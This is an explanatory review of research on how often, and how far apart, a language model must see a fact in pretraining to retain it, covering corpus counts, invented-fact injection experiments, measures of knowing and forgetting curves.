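# How often and how far apart a language model must see a fact in pretraining to retain it

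## What counts as a fact, an exposure and retention

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, a phase called pretraining. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this phase, but some of it is lost before the phase ends because further training keeps changing the internal numbers that store it. Whether the finished model can state a given fact depends on how often the fact appeared during training, and perhaps also on when it appeared, how far apart the appearances were and how the text worded it.

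### From a web page to an answer

In an invented but typical example, a local-history website's page on a minor nineteenth-century botanist includes the sentence "Ada Verhoeven was born in Deventer." Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Ada Verhoeven, born in, Deventer). The triple is the fact, and the sentence is one of many ways to express it.

The developers' software downloads the page, checks its quality, removes near-copies and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then joins the tokens into sequences and groups these into batches. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the full recipe for a family of open models. The model with about 7 billion parameters was trained on 1.1 million batches of roughly 20 million tokens each, or about 22 trillion tokens in all. The Verhoeven sentence, at perhaps ten tokens, would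 make up one two-millionth of one batch.

Processing one batch is a training step. At each position in the text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up how much probability went to the token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss. From the loss the program computes a gradient, which shows for each of the model's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network) in which direction and how strongly a small change would affect the loss. All the weights then move at once:

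new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Most optimizers carry over part of the gradient from earlier steps, so one batch affects the weights over several steps. The model learns Verhoeven's birthplace from only two or three of the sentence's ten tokens, the ones that spell "Deventer", when it has to predict them from the words before.

An exposure is one training step whose batch contains text stating the fact. Two copies of a page that states the fact count as one exposure if they are in the same batch. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, so a four-epoch run normally produces at least four exposures to every fact in the data.

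The learning rate follows a schedule over a training run. For the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, it rose from near zero to 0.0003 over the first 3,000 steps and stayed there until pretraining ended. The family's smallest model used another common schedule, in which the rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. With the cosine schedule, the same sentence changes the weights less if it appears late in training.

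Two more stages follow, mid-training and post-training. Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on selected text, usually with a falling learning rate. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common practice of reducing low-quality text and adding knowledge-dense text. In *K2-Horizon*, mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the first 1.1 trillion. Post-training turns the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good responses and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check.

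Months after the page was downloaded, a user asks the model where Ada Verhoeven was born. The model has no copy of the page, so it uses only its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. If "Deventer" is the most probable, the answer is right. Otherwise the model may name another Dutch town or say it doesn't know.

### Why most facts are rare

Verhoeven's page may well be the only one of its kind. Mentions of people, places and events in ordinary text follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few items account for a large share of mentions and a great many get only one or a handful. People write about what others already read and write about, so a famous subject keeps attracting new pages, while an obscure botanist depends on one enthusiast to write about them. The pattern holds even for countries. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity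 Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A small group, including the United States and France, appeared very often, and the vast majority appeared far less.

The counts followed Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Suppose the same law held for a corpus containing a million different facts, so that the most common appears a million times, the second half a million times, the third a third of a million times, and so on, rounding down. The ten most common facts would then account for about a fifth of all mentions. Nine facts in ten would appear fewer than ten times, and together they would receive about 14% of the mentions. Half of all the facts would appear exactly once. Researchers call the rare facts long-tail facts, and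 a fact that appears only once is a singleton.

Adding text from more sources does little to even out how often different facts appear. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in five training corpora. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others.

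### Four measures of knowing

Studies that ask whether a model "knows" Verhoeven's birthplace may be measuring any of four things, and the results can differ a great deal.

The most sensitive measure of retention is the log-probability of the answer, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Deventer" after the words "Ada Verhoeven was born in". If an exposure raises this probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, the log-probability rises from −9.2 to −7.6. This gain of 1.6 is easy to detect, even though the model would still wrongly answer "Amsterdam".

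Verbatim reproduction is a much harder test. The experimenter gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the original words. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from factual memorization, in which the model retains the content but not necessarily the wording, and notes that models very often learn facts without being able to recite any document that contained them. The number of copies needed for memorization also depends on the test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted Wikipedia passages in the training text of an 8-billion-parameter model. Four copies of a passage produced a clear difference in log-probability, but a test of exact reproduction showed no effect until there were sixteen copies.

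Users want a model to answer correctly even when a question is worded differently from the training text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and had the model complete three increasingly demanding kinds of sentence for each passage. The first repeated a training sentence exactly, the second paraphrased it, and the third required the model to combine several sentences from the passage. Some studies use a looser standard and let the model choose among candidate answers. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, turned each candidate into a full statement ("The capital of Uganda is ...") and counted the fact as known if the model gave the true statement the highest probability. A model can pass this test on facts it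 might never produce unprompted.

Even one correct answer may depend partly on the question's wording. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question about the same person under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, gave the right occupation for David Guetta but the wrong one for Jack Back, his pseudonym. It also named the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, his nickname. In a preliminary test on this model, changing only the name turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right in 23.7% of pairs. Spelling changes had less effect than nicknames and abbreviations. Requiring reliably correct answers across wordings is therefore a stricter standard than most published accuracy figures use.

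These measures can move in opposite directions, so a claim that a model has "forgotten" something means little unless the measure is specified. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked a billion-parameter model through 100 epochs on the same documents. Its average prediction error fell early and stayed low, while its factual recall peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a finished model on twenty invented facts one after another. When the model afterwards failed every question about a fact, the typical such fact had still kept 69% of its original gain in log-probability. Similarly, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that recall and recognition of a fact emerge at different times during pretraining itself.

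Retention is the share of the gain from an exposure that remains after further training. Chang and colleagues gave it an exact form for log-probability, under the name retainability:

retention = (log-probability later − log-probability before) ÷ (log-probability at peak − log-probability before)

"Before" refers to the moment just ahead of the first exposure. The peak is the highest value within 50 steps after the last exposure, which gives the optimizer time to have its full effect. If "Deventer" starts at −9.2, peaks at −7.6 and is at −8.8 a thousand steps later, retention is 0.4 ÷ 1.6, or 25%. Zero means the whole gain has been lost. The ratio does not measure the size of the gain, so a model can retain all of a very small improvement and still be unable to answer. It is also erratic when the gain is close to zero, which is why Chang and colleagues removed outliers before averaging.

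### Why exposures are hard to count

Measuring how retention depends on exposures requires counting the exposures, which is difficult in real corpora. The usual shortcut is to count texts that mention both the subject and the object, but such texts don't always state the fact. "Verhoeven moved from Deventer to Leiden" mentions both without saying where Verhoeven was born. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents containing both names, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace, and then read a random sample of 300. Only 33% contained enough to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were of no use. Christoph and colleagues used a stricter rule, requiring both names to occur in the same sentence, but they also counted sentences that don't express the relation.

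Searching for names also misses passages that state a fact without them, such as a page that gives the birthplace as "the botanist's native town". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that articles also call "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". They labelled every mention of every entity in English Wikipedia, using links, name recognition and software that matches pronouns and descriptions to names, and recorded the training step at which each passage appeared. Over 97% of the passages they retrieved this way were correct matches, even in long result lists, while with string search the figure fell as low as 27%. Their index shows precisely when a model saw passages that mention an entity, but not which of those passages state a particular fact about it.

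A model may also see a fact more or fewer times in training than the fact appears on the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes removing duplicates from trillions of tokens and then repeating the text that a quality filter rated highest. In one example, the procedure drops the bottom 40% of a topic's pages and includes the top 5% seven times. A model might thus see a birthplace seven times if it appears on one well-written page, but never if it appears only on fifty poorly written ones.

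A model can also choose correctly by guessing. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their results implies about a 12% chance of a correct choice for facts with no counted occurrences. Missed mentions could explain this, and so could educated guesses, since a surname like Verhoeven suggests the Netherlands.

Studies based on such counts have still found that accuracy rises with frequency, but they cannot easily separate frequency from spacing, the amount of training between successive exposures. In a well-shuffled run of 1.1 million steps, a fact with 1,000 exposures appears every 1,100 steps on average, and a fact with ten appears every 110,000. The more frequent fact is therefore more closely spaced, and it probably also appears in more varied wording.

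### Why researchers invent facts

An invented fact avoids most of these problems. No model has been trained on it before, so the exposure count starts at zero, and the experimenter controls the number, timing and wording of the exposures. Chang and colleagues took partly trained versions of OLMo, resumed the original training on its ordinary data and, every 100 steps, replaced a small part of the batch with invented passages. They inserted some passages ten times in identical wording, some ten times in paraphrase, and some only once. *Learned, Then Lost (2026)* uses a single exposure, one row of text among the 256 in step 200 of a 9,536-step run. A fixed random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a second run without that row can serve as the comparison.

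A comparison of this kind is needed because log-probabilities also change for reasons other than exposure. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with some of its text replaced by real documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and chose one of each pair at random to include. Scientific papers included once gained 0.023 more log-probability per token than their held-out partners. The held-out papers also gained 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Without them, the experimenters would have mistaken this general improvement for an effect of exposure.

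The method has weaknesses. Nothing else in the corpus relates to an invented government of Mars, whereas family histories, maps and lists of local notables indirectly support a real birthplace. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made their fictional documents resemble ordinary web pages and discarded questions that a strong model could answer without seeing the documents, but some of their results still suggest that the trained model relied more on the general character of the fictional text than on individual facts in it. Most of these experiments also use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, well below the 375 billion of the largest K2-Horizon model.

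Invented facts allow a test that natural text does not. A researcher can show a model two invented birthplaces ten times each during a run of 1.1 million steps, with all ten exposures to the first falling within a thousand steps and those to the second spaced 110,000 steps apart. The researcher can then check whether the finished model retains both facts equally well, and whether it matters if the clustered exposures come near the beginning or the end of the run.

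## How often a fact must appear before a model answers correctly

The number of exposures a model needs varies from fact to fact. In two recent experiments with invented facts, small models needed from a handful to several hundred exposures, depending on the surrounding text and the test. Document counts from real corpora suggest much slower learning, because large models still miss many answers after thousands of relevant documents. But a document count is a poor measure of exposures, so the two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to.

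### Counting documents in real corpora

Most later work starts from a corpus study by Kandpal and colleagues. They took questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and ran entity-linking software over 2.1 terabytes of training text. The software matches each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For each question, they counted the documents that named both its subject and its answer. Each prompt gave the model four solved examples before the question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

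Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Model size mattered too. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

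Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at how well human annotators answered Natural Questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern.

They also tested causation directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web corpus, and sampling 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts. Then they deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. The two models hardly differed on questions that had lost only a few, because the first model had answered few of those correctly anyway. This is good evidence that the documents mattered, but weaker evidence of how many statements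 of a fact a model needs, because the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, including much other text about the same people and places.

### The forecast of a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. A straight line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Extrapolated, the line reaches human accuracy at more than 10^18 parameters. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example instead, and the required size varied between question sets and model families. Even 10^15 parameters is almost four orders of magnitude more than the largest model on the plot has.

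The linear trend has held up better than the forecast. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models on them, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91), by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Among models of the same size, newer ones improved by an estimated 0.13 points a month, which is not distinguishable from zero. Li had expected about 1.3 points a month, based on reasoning benchmarks. These results suggest that the better training methods that made small models much better at reasoning have not noticeably improved their knowledge of obscure facts.

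Li's method probably makes the relation with model size look somewhat tidier than it is. The filtering step dropped questions that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong, so the remaining questions are more likely to be ones on which larger models do better.

Li also gives a reason to distrust long extrapolations. Within one tier of obscurity, accuracy should follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the ceiling. Averaging seven such curves with different midpoints gives a nearly straight line. Kandpal and colleagues, however, fitted their line to a single band of rare questions, on which every BLOOM model did poorly. If those models were all on the early, shallow part of an S-curve, the line would greatly overstate the model size needed.

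Recent commercial models do far better on hard factual questions than the forecast suggests. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It contains difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models must answer from memory. At launch, even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The highest accuracy the company listed was 57% by spring 2026 and 67% by September. In October it removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 led on the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at the start of November with 68%.

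These scores don't test the forecast itself, because the questions have no document counts and the developers of the leading models don't publish the models' sizes. Some of the improvement may also come from models attempting more questions. The research group Epoch AI runs a different set of 1,000 factual questions, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. After Epoch AI added an instruction to guess in August 2026, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it tested again. Still, there is little reason now to treat a quintillion parameters, about 600,000 times the size of the largest model in Li's sample, as a requirement.

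### Exposure curves for invented facts

Experiments with invented facts avoid the counting problem. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) needed exact exposure counts to test whether a fact learned in one language helps a model answer in another. They invented 2,048 facts, one of which was that "Arqous" is a spice extracted from celery stalks. A language model expanded each fact into 200 to 300 short documents in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. As a first check, the researchers mixed these documents at different rates into the training text of 360-million-parameter models, each trained on one language. They then tested each fact with five four-choice questions that never appeared in training.

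The English model's accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures, compared with 25% expected from guessing, to 96%. It climbed quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Gaber and colleagues describe the rise as roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of exposures adds a similar amount. If the curve between those two scores were exactly logarithmic, each doubling would add about six points, so going from 500 exposures to 1,000 would add only as much as going from one to two.

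The figure of 1,000 is specific to this set-up. The standard run for a model of this size had 4,600 steps, so a fact with 1,000 exposures came up about every five steps, compared with about every 230 steps for a fact with 20 exposures. The model had therefore nearly always seen the 1,000-exposure fact just before training ended. More frequent facts were thus also more closely spaced and more recently seen, as in natural text. Since each fact had at most 300 documents, 1,000 exposures also meant seeing each document several times. A score of 96% leaves little room for improvement, so the plateau may be partly due to the test.

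Gaber and colleagues repeated the exercise with a second dataset of invented people who had common first and last names. Accuracy started at 60% with no exposures and levelled off around 87%. They suspect the model could answer some questions without having seen the facts, because real people had the same names or because the generated questions were flawed.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured a second curve with a different test. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They inserted short biographies of these people into a billion tokens of educational web text, where each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. A model with about 42 million parameters, trained on this text, had to complete a sentence from the biographies, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The model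 rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall passed 20% at roughly ten exposures and 80% at roughly 100.

These numbers are lower than those of Gaber and colleagues even though the model was much smaller. One likely reason is that the test sentences used the same wording as the training text. When Lu and Zhang trained the same architecture on biographies alone, the curve was steepest at around two to four exposures by the end of training, compared with about 32 in web text. The web-text run was also about 15 times longer, so 32 exposures were about 950 steps apart instead of about 60. The higher requirement could come from competition with the web text, forgetting over the longer gaps, or both.

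Lu and Zhang mainly studied the effect of training with 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves computation. In web text, the 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall as the 16-bit model, although its average loss on held-out text was only about 2% higher. Average loss is a poor guide to this difference because it mostly reflects common material. In the biographies-only runs, half of all the tokens that stated a fact were about people who appeared 256 times, and both models already recalled those facts well.

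### Why natural text suggests slower learning

A model with 360 million parameters reached 96% accuracy after about 1,000 exposures, while BLOOM-176B, almost 500 times larger, scored just above 55% with 10,000 relevant documents. Gaber and colleagues suggest that corpus studies overcount exposures, because many documents mention an entity without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues' own check supports this, since only a third of the documents they sampled contained enough information to answer the question.

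But overcounting by a constant factor would not explain much. If exactly one in three relevant documents stated the fact, 10,000 of them would still provide more than 3,000 exposures, well past the point where Gaber and colleagues' curve levelled off. On a logarithmic scale, a constant factor shifts the whole curve sideways without making it flatter.

Uneven overcounting has a larger effect. Suppose two questions each have 10,000 relevant documents. For the first question, 6,000 of them state the answer, but for the second only 20 do, because the two entities usually appear together for other reasons. A model may well learn only the first fact, but both questions fall in the same band, so the band's accuracy would be 50%. If this happens more often with famous entities, which appear together in many contexts, it would flatten the curve most at the high end.

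The tests also differ. Choosing among four options is easier than producing an exact answer, and a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. The invented documents were only about 20 tokens long and said little except the fact, while a web page may mention a birthplace once in a thousand words. The same number of exposures is also much closer together in a short run. At 1,000 exposures, an invented fact appeared in about one batch in five. In the 1.1-million-step run of K2-Horizon, those exposures would be 1,100 steps apart, leaving far more time to forget between them. So although the natural counts probably exaggerate how slowly models learn, the controlled curves may make learning look faster than it is in a full-scale run.

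### What a count leaves out

The most common mistake is to count how often an entity appears instead of how often the fact appears. Thousands of pages might discuss Ada Verhoeven's plant drawings while only one gives her birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy correlated overall with counts of the question entity alone or the answer entity alone, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. The overall correlation arose only because common entities also tend to appear together more often.

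Counts of whole topics have a similar weakness. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They scored each reference for accuracy and, for the 16 models with a conventional (dense) architecture, fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Together, P and S explained 60% of the variation. In a simpler straight-line fit, having ten times as many works on a topic was associated with a gain of about 0.08 in quality. But a topic with more works also has a wider range of works to cite, and the effect of having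 more facts can't be separated from the effect of repeating each one using S alone. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect additional papers mostly to add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

Popular entities also have an advantage that counting a particular fact's appearances doesn't measure. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* trained finished models further on updated facts. The models picked up new facts about entities that had been common in pretraining, at least for a few epochs. Training on facts about rare entities produced little or no gain, and the models never learned some of those facts. A new fact about France may need fewer exposures than a new fact about Verhoeven, because the model already knows so much about France that it can connect to the new fact. In a corpus study, this advantage looks like an effect of the fact's own frequency.

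Near-duplicates also make document counts misleading. If fifty websites copy the same sentence about Verhoeven, a simple count gives fifty documents. The model trains on fifty repetitions of one wording if all the copies survive duplicate removal, and perhaps only one if they don't. Fifty writers each stating the fact in their own words would give the model more varied contexts from which to learn it. Researchers also can't treat the copies as fifty independent observations of how varied wording affects learning.

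Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, found no clear relation between how often a document's names appeared in the training text and how much better a model answered questions about the real document than about a fictitious version. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made fictitious versions by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning required the same. OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered about 81% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 76% with the fictitious ones. If frequent exposure to names produced this gap, it should be larger for documents whose names were more common in the training text. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03.

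The interval allows at most a small positive correlation in this sample, so the average frequency of names in a document seems a poor predictor of how much familiarity helps a model reason about it. This does not conflict with the exposure curves, because the model was given the document while answering, whereas the curves concern facts that a model must recall from its weights. The articles were also all about famous topics, which excludes the rare names for which frequency should matter most, and averaging over all the names in a document reduces the remaining differences. The analysis covered only one model.

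### Gradual learning that looks like a threshold

Lu and Zhang found that models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. The first eight exposures may do nothing, or every exposure may help a little but a test that marks answers only right or wrong would not detect the early gains.

Suppose the log-probability of "Deventer" as Verhoeven's birthplace starts at −9.2 and grows smoothly with the number of exposures n:

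log-probability = −9.2 + 1.2 × log₂(1 + n)

The first exposure adds 1.2 to the log-probability of "Deventer", and later ones add less and less. Suppose also that the model's leading wrong answer, "Amsterdam", stays at a probability of 10%, or a log-probability of −2.3. After 31 exposures, "Deventer" has reached a log-probability of −3.2, or a probability of about 4%, so a model that always outputs its most probable answer still outputs "Amsterdam". The 53rd exposure adds only 0.03 to the log-probability, but that is enough to make "Deventer" more probable than "Amsterdam" and change the model's answer.

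A real test covers many facts, and each has its own tipping point, because some start with a higher probability or a weaker competing answer. The spread of these tipping points determines the shape of the accuracy curve. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 1,000 exposures, accuracy rises in a straight line on that scale and reaches 50% at 100 exposures. If every fact reaches its tipping point between 50 and 60 exposures, accuracy rises from zero to 100% within that range. The log-probabilities could grow just as smoothly in both cases. Similarly, in Lu and Zhang's mathematical model, each exposure adds some progress, and the language model recalls a fact once the total passes that fact's own threshold. For simplicity, they leave out forgetting.

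The rise in accuracy looks more sudden when scoring requires the whole answer to be correct. If an answer has four tokens and the model has a 50% chance of sampling each one correctly, it produces the whole answer only about 6% of the time. Raising the chance per token to 90% raises the success rate to about 66%, more than ten times as high.

Accuracy can level off as a fact becomes more frequent even if there is no memorization threshold. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the citation counts of 100 papers with the accuracy of the references that a model generated for them. Accuracy stopped rising at a log citation count of about 7 (roughly 1,100 citations if the logarithm is natural), and the paper presents this as a sign of a memorization threshold. But any score with a maximum has to flatten as it approaches that maximum. This ceiling could also produce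 the smaller variation in errors that the paper reports at high citation counts. Citation counts are also only a rough proxy for how often a reference appeared in the training text.

Log-probability measured at low exposure counts can help show whether a model learns a fact gradually or only after a threshold number of exposures. If learning is gradual, the log-probability of the right answer should rise while the model still gets the question wrong. If there is a threshold, as there might be when a model lacks the capacity to store every fact, the log-probability should stay flat until the model reaches it. The OLMo 2 experiment of Banaei and colleagues favours gradual learning, at least for the text of whole documents. A single exposure added about 0.022 to the log-probability per token, and in 85% of pairs the document the model had seen gained more than the one it had not.

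## What one exposure adds and how quickly it fades

Banaei and colleagues measured the gains that remained in OLMo 2 1B at the end of mid-training, often thousands of steps after the exposure, so their results don't show how large each gain was at first or how fast it shrank. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tracked both step by step, in an experiment that later work on how models acquire and lose facts builds on. They found that an exposure raises the probability of a fact almost at once, and that the gain then fades, quickly at first and more slowly later. They also proposed that gains never accumulate for facts whose exposures are too far apart, but the evidence for this is weaker.

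### The injection experiment

Chang and colleagues resumed OLMo's training from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. They used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each from three stages of pretraining: early (about 170 billion tokens), middle (500 billion) and late (1.5 trillion).

GPT-4 wrote the 120 invented passages. The model saw 40 of them ten times in identical form, 40 ten times in paraphrased form, and 40 only once. At each exposure, the passage filled the start of one of the 2,048 sequences in a batch of about 4.2 million tokens. After 1,000 steps the exposures were over, and the model trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

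After each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability of the right ending for 15 test sentences per passage, five each of the exact, paraphrased and combined kinds. They called the size of the jump after an exposure its effectivity:

effectivity = log-probability at peak − log-probability just before the exposure

The peak is again the highest value within 50 steps. By then, the gradient's weight in the optimizer's running average has fallen to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the original. The exposure that raised "Deventer" from −9.2 to −7.6 has an effectivity of 1.6.

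### A jump and then a decline

The log-probability rose after every exposure and then fell until the next one. The rise was largest for exact test sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. When exposures were 100 steps apart, each came before the previous gain had disappeared, so the gains added up. The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects.

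A model's average prediction error can improve even as it forgets specific facts. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model, on one collection of text and then on another. During the second phase, its perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) on the first collection kept improving because it got better at predicting ordinary words. But on passages about people and things that were more common in the first collection than in the second, its ability to reproduce names and the text around them dropped sharply and recovered slowly.

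In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, even when both trained at the same learning rate. The smaller model's early checkpoint fluctuated so much that most of its forgetting curves could not be fitted with a line.

More pretraining, however, did not make the jumps larger. The falling learning rate could have hidden an improvement, because the late 7-billion-parameter checkpoint resumed at 0.0001 and the early one at 0.00028. Chang and colleagues therefore trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, and the later ones still showed no advantage. They suggest that long training on large datasets helps mainly because the model sees more facts more often, not because it learns more from each exposure.

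A model's ability to learn new facts may decline as pretraining proceeds. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) inserted the same invented passages while training OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts. Later checkpoints learned less about the invented subjects, and their scores on six general tests fell further. They attribute this to activity in the network becoming concentrated in a small set of components, so that new information repeatedly overwrites what those components store. When they increased the activity of little-used components, the model learned more and forgot less.

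Their conditions were harsher than Chang and colleagues', with an abrupt change of subject and a main learning rate of 0.0004, well above the rate the late checkpoints had reached. They also measured the result after the whole training run instead of the immediate jump. In both studies, additional pretraining didn't improve a model's uptake of new facts. Whether it does harm probably depends on how training continues.

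### The speed of forgetting

Chang and colleagues describe forgetting as a power law. Under a power law, retention would be proportional to elapsed time raised to some negative power, and would approach zero without ever reaching it. The equation they actually fitted has a different shape:

retention at t₂ − retention at t₁ = −a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two times after the last peak, and a is the decay constant. Retention falls in a straight line against the logarithm of time, and the line eventually reaches zero.

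The equation doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but other figures in the paper show that it is 10. For the middle checkpoint of the larger model, with identical wording and exact test sentences, the retention line reaches zero at 11.02 on a scale labelled as the logarithm of tokens. With natural logarithms, that would be about 61,000 tokens, or 1.5% of a single batch, which is impossible because the model still retained part of its gain many hundreds of batches later. With base 10, it is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The slope is also consistent with base 10. The decay constant in this case is 0.25, and if that is the loss per tenfold increase in time, the line starts from 100% after two or three steps, as it should. With natural logarithms, retention would stay above 100% for the first 450 steps.

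The decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model, at the normal batch size of 2,048 sequences and at a reduced size of 128, were:

| Wording of exposures | Test sentence | Early, 2,048 | Middle, 2,048 | Late, 2,048 | Early, 128 | Middle, 128 | Late, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Exact | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Identical | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
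| Identical | Combination | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Varied | Exact | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Varied | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Varied | Combination | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For the middle checkpoint, with identical wording and exact test sentences, the fitted line is

retention = 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 ÷ steps since the peak)

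This gives 85% of the gain remaining after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and 35% after 1,000. The model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as in the next 900. If "Deventer" gained 1.6 in log-probability, about 0.96 would remain after 100 steps and 0.56 after 1,000. The constants for identical wording are lower at the late checkpoint because its learning rate is lower; the difference disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same rate.

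The line fits the averaged measurements well, with R² above 0.80 for exact and paraphrased test sentences and above 0.65 for combinations. A true power law might fit about as well over the same range. If it matched the line at 10 and 1,000 steps, it would give 54% of the gain remaining at 100 steps, where the line gives 60%. The two differ mainly at longer times. At 25,000 steps, the power law would give 19% remaining and the line none.

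### Identical and varied wording

Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger jumps than ten paraphrases on all three kinds of test sentence. This is surprising because developers remove duplicates from training text to improve their models. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that the model forgets identical wording faster. At the normal batch size, the larger model's decay constants were higher for identical wording in seven of nine comparisons, the same in one and lower in one. About 1,100 steps after the last exposure, the advantage of identical copies had disappeared, and both groups of passages had similar log-probabilities.

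The difference in forgetting speed is also inconsistent. In the middle checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, gains from paraphrases faded slightly faster on two of the three kinds of test and equally fast on the third. The larger model also showed hardly any difference with the smaller batches. Each condition used a different set of 40 passages, so some of the difference may come from the passages.

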